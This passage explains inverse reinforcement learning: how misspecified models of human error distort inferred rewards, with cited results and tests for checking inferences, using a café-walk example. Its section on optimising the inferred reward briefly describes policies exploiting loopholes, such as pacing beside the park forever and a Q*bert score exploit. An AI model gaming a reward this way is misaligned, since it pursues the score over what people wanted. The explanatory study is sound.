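Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is probably much longer than the three above, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they offer for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly.

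The wrong explanation could lead to very large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to a machine that knows nothing about the planner. Whatever the machine does, under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

### Breaking the tie

People often agree about each other's aims, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. The Boltzmann model with a positive β makes such an assumption, that people choose better options more often. This excludes a person who plans as badly as possible. It also excludes a person who wants nothing, because the model predicts that such a person would choose at random. Most inverse reinforcement learning therefore avoids the problem by making an assumption that the recordings can't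 confirm.

Knowing how well someone plans can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* relies on a declared limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal. Someone who likes the park scores −5 on the park route and −6 on the direct one. With the signs reversed, the park route scores 5 and the direct route 6, so the walker loses a point by passing the park, and a limit of half a point excludes the reversed reward. The learner also has to fix the scale of the rewards, because dividing every score by ten would shrink the loss to a tenth of a point, which is within the limit. The paper does this by requiring non-negative rewards that add up to 1. No limit can exclude the possibility that the person wants nothing, because then no route would lose them any points.

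Another solution is to collect some behaviour for which the goal is known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (*Supervised Reward Inference*, 2025) train a neural network on many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. The network learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. They prove that, given enough data and a suitable network, its predictions approach the best possible from that behaviour. This holds only if people behave in new tasks as they did in the labelled ones.

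In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues inferred a reward from these gestures and trained a policy on it. On a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means exactly at the goal, the policy scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

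The amount of labelled data needed depends on the task. In a harder test, the arm circled around a wrong position, and the network had to work out the right one:

| Labelled states per task | Reaching, 80 tasks | Reaching, 1,280 tasks | Pick and place, 80 tasks | Pick and place, 1,280 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

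For reaching, 80 tasks were enough for a fairly good result, but only with 1,000 labelled states each. A simulator can easily supply these 80,000 labels, but a person would find providing them tedious. All the demonstrations came from scripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people's mistakes are regular enough for a network to learn them from this much data.

### What a small error in the model can cost

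Any model of how people err will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much this matters for a learner that picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. The paper measures error in the human model by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's action probabilities match the person's and grows as they differ. It measures error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

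A tiny error in the model of human behavior can provably make the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, any set of recordings can be used to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the reward error is more than half the largest possible.

The example hides the difference between the invented person and the model at the recorded action. Actions are numbers between 0 and 1. The person follows the model unless their reward parameter is almost zero. Then they are a billion times more likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is a trillionth wide, it accounts for only about one choice in a thousand, so the person and the model look nearly identical. From the recording, a learner that knew about the interval would infer that the parameter was almost zero,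 while one that didn't might infer that it was almost 1.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their main result is more hopeful. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameter changes, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Roughly, the condition is that an action can't become less likely as a reward rises and then more likely as the reward rises further. It holds for many ordinary biases, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

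The bound may be loose even when the condition holds. Suppose the learner knows that the park is worth between 0 and 4 points, and that a Boltzmann walker chooses between the park route and the direct street. With β = 1, c is about 0.1, so an average divergence of 0.01 limits the average squared error to 0.19, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4 points. With β = 5, c is about 0.001, and the same divergence gives a limit of about 18, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 16. A walker with β = 5 nearly always makes the same choice, so a small change in their behaviour could reflect a large change in what the park is worth to them.

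In simulated grids and the game Lunar Lander, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the learner's model of the person diverged from the person's actual behaviour, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. They treated this policy as the real player. As they changed the learner's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this policy, the learner got better at estimating where the player was trying to land.

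That is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Each new model was also a blend that contained more of the correct model than the last. A researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another in place can't be sure that the new model is closer to the correct one.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and work out which errors in the model of the demonstrator leave the inferred reward usable. By one standard, the inferred reward is usable if it has the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

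| The learner assumes | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | No error is harmless | No error is harmless |
| Boltzmann model | Harmless if the person tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Harmless if only β is wrong |
| Reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | No simple rule | Harmless if only the size of the bonus is wrong |

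This is a strong argument for allowing for noise, but the Boltzmann model doesn't account for systematic mistakes. A walker who wrongly believes that the direct street is closed, or who passes the park out of habit, takes the worse route most often. The learner may then mistake that route for the best one.

Even by this theory, a wrong β is harmless only in the environment where the person was observed. Earlier, two park values fitted the same walks, each with a different β. Both make the park route the better one at home, so by this theory the choice between them is harmless there, but they lead to different routes in a town with a longer detour. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee that an inferred reward will carry over to every new environment, even if the model of the person is correct.

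The learner must also know how much the person discounts later rewards and how actions affect the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 is the largest possible difference. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about either the discount or the effects of actions, an error of 0.5 can't be ruled out. In the 2022 paper, they had supposed that such small mistakes would probably do little harm.

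People with opposite preferences can also behave almost identically. Suppose one person prefers the park route by a hundredth of a point and another prefers the direct street by the same amount. With β = 1, the first takes the park route on 50.25 per cent of walks and the second on 49.75 per cent. It would take tens of thousands of recordings to tell them apart.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and for measuring reward error by a distance that can be large between equivalent rewards and small between opposite ones. The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues describe the average case when the recordings can identify the reward and behaviour changes smoothly with it.

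On discounting, the results are closer than they seem. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount can cause:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit on the divergence is 0.31 for discounts of 0.50 and 0.49, but 400 for discounts of 0.99 and 0.98. A model that gives a 50% chance to an action someone always takes has a divergence of only 0.69, so the optimistic theory offers no useful guarantee for someone who plans far ahead.

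Chan and colleagues showed in simulations that a wrong model of the person can do more damage than the person's mistakes. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one.

Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a learner's mistake about which options the person is considering can be catastrophic.

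*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder result for a narrower problem, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learner can watch the person in several environments. If the person falls short of the assumed behaviour, the machine's performance drops by an extra amount proportional to that shortfall, rather than by an unlimited amount. However, the learner must know which features matter and how each environment works.

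### Predicting behaviour the learner has not seen

The weakest test is to leave some recordings out of training and check how well the inferred goal predicts them. If the predictions are poor, something is wrong with the goal or the error model. Good predictions are little evidence that the goal is right, because a model in which the person wants nothing would also pass, as would one in which the person plans as badly as possible.

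It helps to test the inferred goal on whole situations hidden from the learner instead of on random hidden moves, because a learner that has seen seven moves of a walk to a café can guess the eighth without knowing the goal. The goal's predictions in these new situations can be compared with those of a policy cloned from the demonstrations. If they are no better, the inferred goal hasn't yet added anything.

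### Changing the situation

A stronger test puts the person somewhere that the rival goals call for different actions. For the café walker, three observations would be enough to separate the four explanations if the person made no further slips:

| Observation | Slip | False belief | Likes the park | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trip the next day | direct | park | park | park |
| The same trip after an announcement that the direct street is open | direct | direct | park | park |
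| A trip in a new town, where the park route is two steps longer | direct | direct | park | direct |

The announcement distinguishes a false belief from a liking for the park, as in the earlier calculation, but that calculation did not include habit. Someone with a firm habit would ignore the announcement, as would someone who likes the park, so only the new town can distinguish habit from liking.

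The announcement might also influence the person. Some people will hear "the direct street is open" as a suggestion and take that street to be polite, and others won't believe it. Mentioning several open streets and watching more than one walk afterwards would be better.

Villin and colleagues tested how well rewards carry over to new situations in small simulated worlds with 20 states. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then measured the worst loss that its policies suffered across 1,000 new environments, in which the same actions had different effects. Lower numbers are better:

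| Method | Training environments all equally different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward did worse than cloning. It did much better once the learner had seen the same goal pursued in several environments, particularly when these were quite different from each other. These results qualify the usual argument for inferring a reward, which is that it carries over to new situations better than a copied policy does.

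### Optimising the reward and looking at the result

Another test is to train a new policy on the inferred reward alone and watch what it does. This often exposes faults that comparing recorded routes would miss.

Suppose a learner compares only the park route with the direct street, and infers that each of the six park blocks adds 1.2 points and each step subtracts 1. The park route then totals −0.8 and the direct route −6, so this reward explains why the person chose the park route. But a machine that optimises this reward gains 0.2 points for every block it walks beside the park, so it does best by pacing up and down there forever and never reaches the café.

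Schwarzer and colleagues found in practice that when their labelled states didn't cover everything a new policy might try, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit. They suggest collecting more labels in the states the new policy visits. The test could then be used to repair the reward as well as check it.

Whoever does the inspection has to know what the demonstrator wanted, because a policy that exploits a loophole in Q*bert looks excellent to anyone who sees only the score. The test should also cover more than one environment, because Hong and colleagues warn that in some environments a slight difference between two rewards causes a large loss.

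### Measuring the distance between rewards

In a simulation, where the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the inferred one directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing what anyone should do. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which removes irrelevant differences first:

1. Find every reward that ranks policies the same way because it differs only by two kinds of adjustment. One gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, allowing for the discount, on leaving. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.
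2. From these, take the reward with the smallest overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Divide it by that size, so that scale no longer matters.
4. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results.

For a single choice between routes, the first two steps just subtract the average score. Suppose a riverside route to the café takes seven steps:

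| Reward | Direct | Park | Riverside | Ordinary distance from top row | STARC distance from top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the park | −6 | −5 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, doubled | −12 | −10 | −14 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Wants only to arrive | −6 | −8 | −7 | 3 | 0.87 |

Ordinary distance makes the doubled reward seem much further from the original than the reward of someone who doesn't care about the park is. STARC is a more useful measure here.

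EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, is another well-known distance between rewards designed to ignore differences in scale and entry bonuses. Skalse and Abate argue against using it for their kind of analysis. STARC takes account of how actions work in a particular environment, so a distance of zero there doesn't guarantee that two rewards will agree in a different environment.

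With real people, the true reward isn't available for comparison. A team can still measure the distance between the rewards inferred under two plausible models of human error. If the distance is large, the inferred reward depends on the choice of model. A small distance is reassuring, but both models may share the same mistake.

### Shuffling the labels

If the learner produces intention labels instead of a reward, the team can train one policy on the real labels and another on shuffled ones. If the policy trained on real labels does no better, the labels probably contain nothing useful. The team should shuffle labels only within a task and keep each label's frequency unchanged, because using labels from unrelated puzzles gave a result that was hard to interpret.

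Shuffling tests whether the labels describe something real about behaviour, not whether the person would endorse the goal they name. Labels can therefore pass this test and still name the wrong goal, as "heading for the wrong rectangle" might.

### Asking the person

Asking the person can provide evidence that no recording contains. A good question offers a choice for which the remaining explanations predict different answers. "If the two routes were equally long, which would you take?" is better than "Do you like parks?", because many people like parks but wouldn't walk two extra blocks to pass one. Someone who takes the park route from habit might answer that they have no preference, which their walks alone couldn't show.

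People's answers about their goals are also behaviour, and they contain errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one side. People also tend to overlook their own biases. Asking in more than one way, without suggesting an answer, and comparing the answers with what the person does next can therefore help.

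### Choosing the most informative question

In *active learning*, the learner chooses what to observe or ask next. A common method calculates how much each possible test should reduce the learner's uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the information in one fair coin toss.

Suppose after a week of park walks, the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to a false belief, 0.3 to a liking for the park and 0.2 to a habit. To keep the sums simple, assume people now act exactly as in the table of observations above.

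- Watching the same trip again gives 0 bits, because all three explanations predict the park route.
- Announcing that the street is open gives 1 bit, because the person is equally likely to go either way afterwards.
- Watching a trip in the new town gives 0.88 bits, because there is a 30 per cent chance of the park route and a 70 per cent chance of the direct one.

The learner should therefore make the announcement. If the person still takes the park route, the probabilities become 0.6 for a liking and 0.4 for a habit, and the trip in the new town would then provide 0.97 bits of information.

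The best question can change with the machine's job. If the machine will only plan walks in other towns, it needs to know whether the person likes parks. The trip in the new town fully answers this. The announcement provides only 0.40 bits about it on average, since a person who ignores the announcement might be acting out of habit. A machine that chose the question with the most information overall would start with the announcement, which is less useful for this job.

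Villin and colleagues build this concern into their method. The learner picks the environment in which to watch the person next by calculating

gain = largest value of (what the environment would reveal) / (what earlier demonstrations revealed)

taken over all the ways in which the reward could vary. An environment scores highly if behaviour there depends strongly on some part of the reward that the learner still knows little about. The estimate is unreliable at first, so the learner begins by trying each environment in turn.

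They prove that after this warm-up, the machine's worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Having more environments to choose from lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow the improvement afterwards. In a new environment, the machine may also incur a loss from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations can't remove that loss.

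In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. When it chose actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the fully active one, so the warm-up that the proof requires was unnecessary here. In another experiment, where all the environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them gave no advantage.

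The learner often chose mazes with no solution. If walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. A real person might look for a way through, give up or decide that the experiment was broken. Any of these reactions would lead to a wrong inference, because the method assumes that the expert behaves according to a known formula. The method has been shown to work only with simulated experts, so a team using it with people should leave out situations those people would find absurd.

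### Signs that an inference has gone wrong

Several warning signs are cheap to look for, even without the true reward:

- A slight change in the discount, β or the threshold for sub-goals changes the inferred goal. The answer then comes largely from the settings.
- The inferred reward is nearly constant, or the estimated β is close to zero. The learner is treating almost everything the person does as noise.
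- The reward gives points for each recorded move and is flat everywhere else. It has memorised the recordings, as in the explanation that rewarded every step of the café walk.
- The learner grows more confident with each recording of the same situation, but its predictions elsewhere don't improve.
- Its mistakes all go in one direction. Random slips should scatter, so a person who keeps choosing the longer route against the learner's predictions probably has a reason that the model leaves out.
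- A policy trained on the reward scores far higher than the person did, and the person dislikes the result.
- People keep overriding the machine in the same place. If the walker turns off the directions at the front door every morning, the learner should reconsider the goal before it counts this as another human error.
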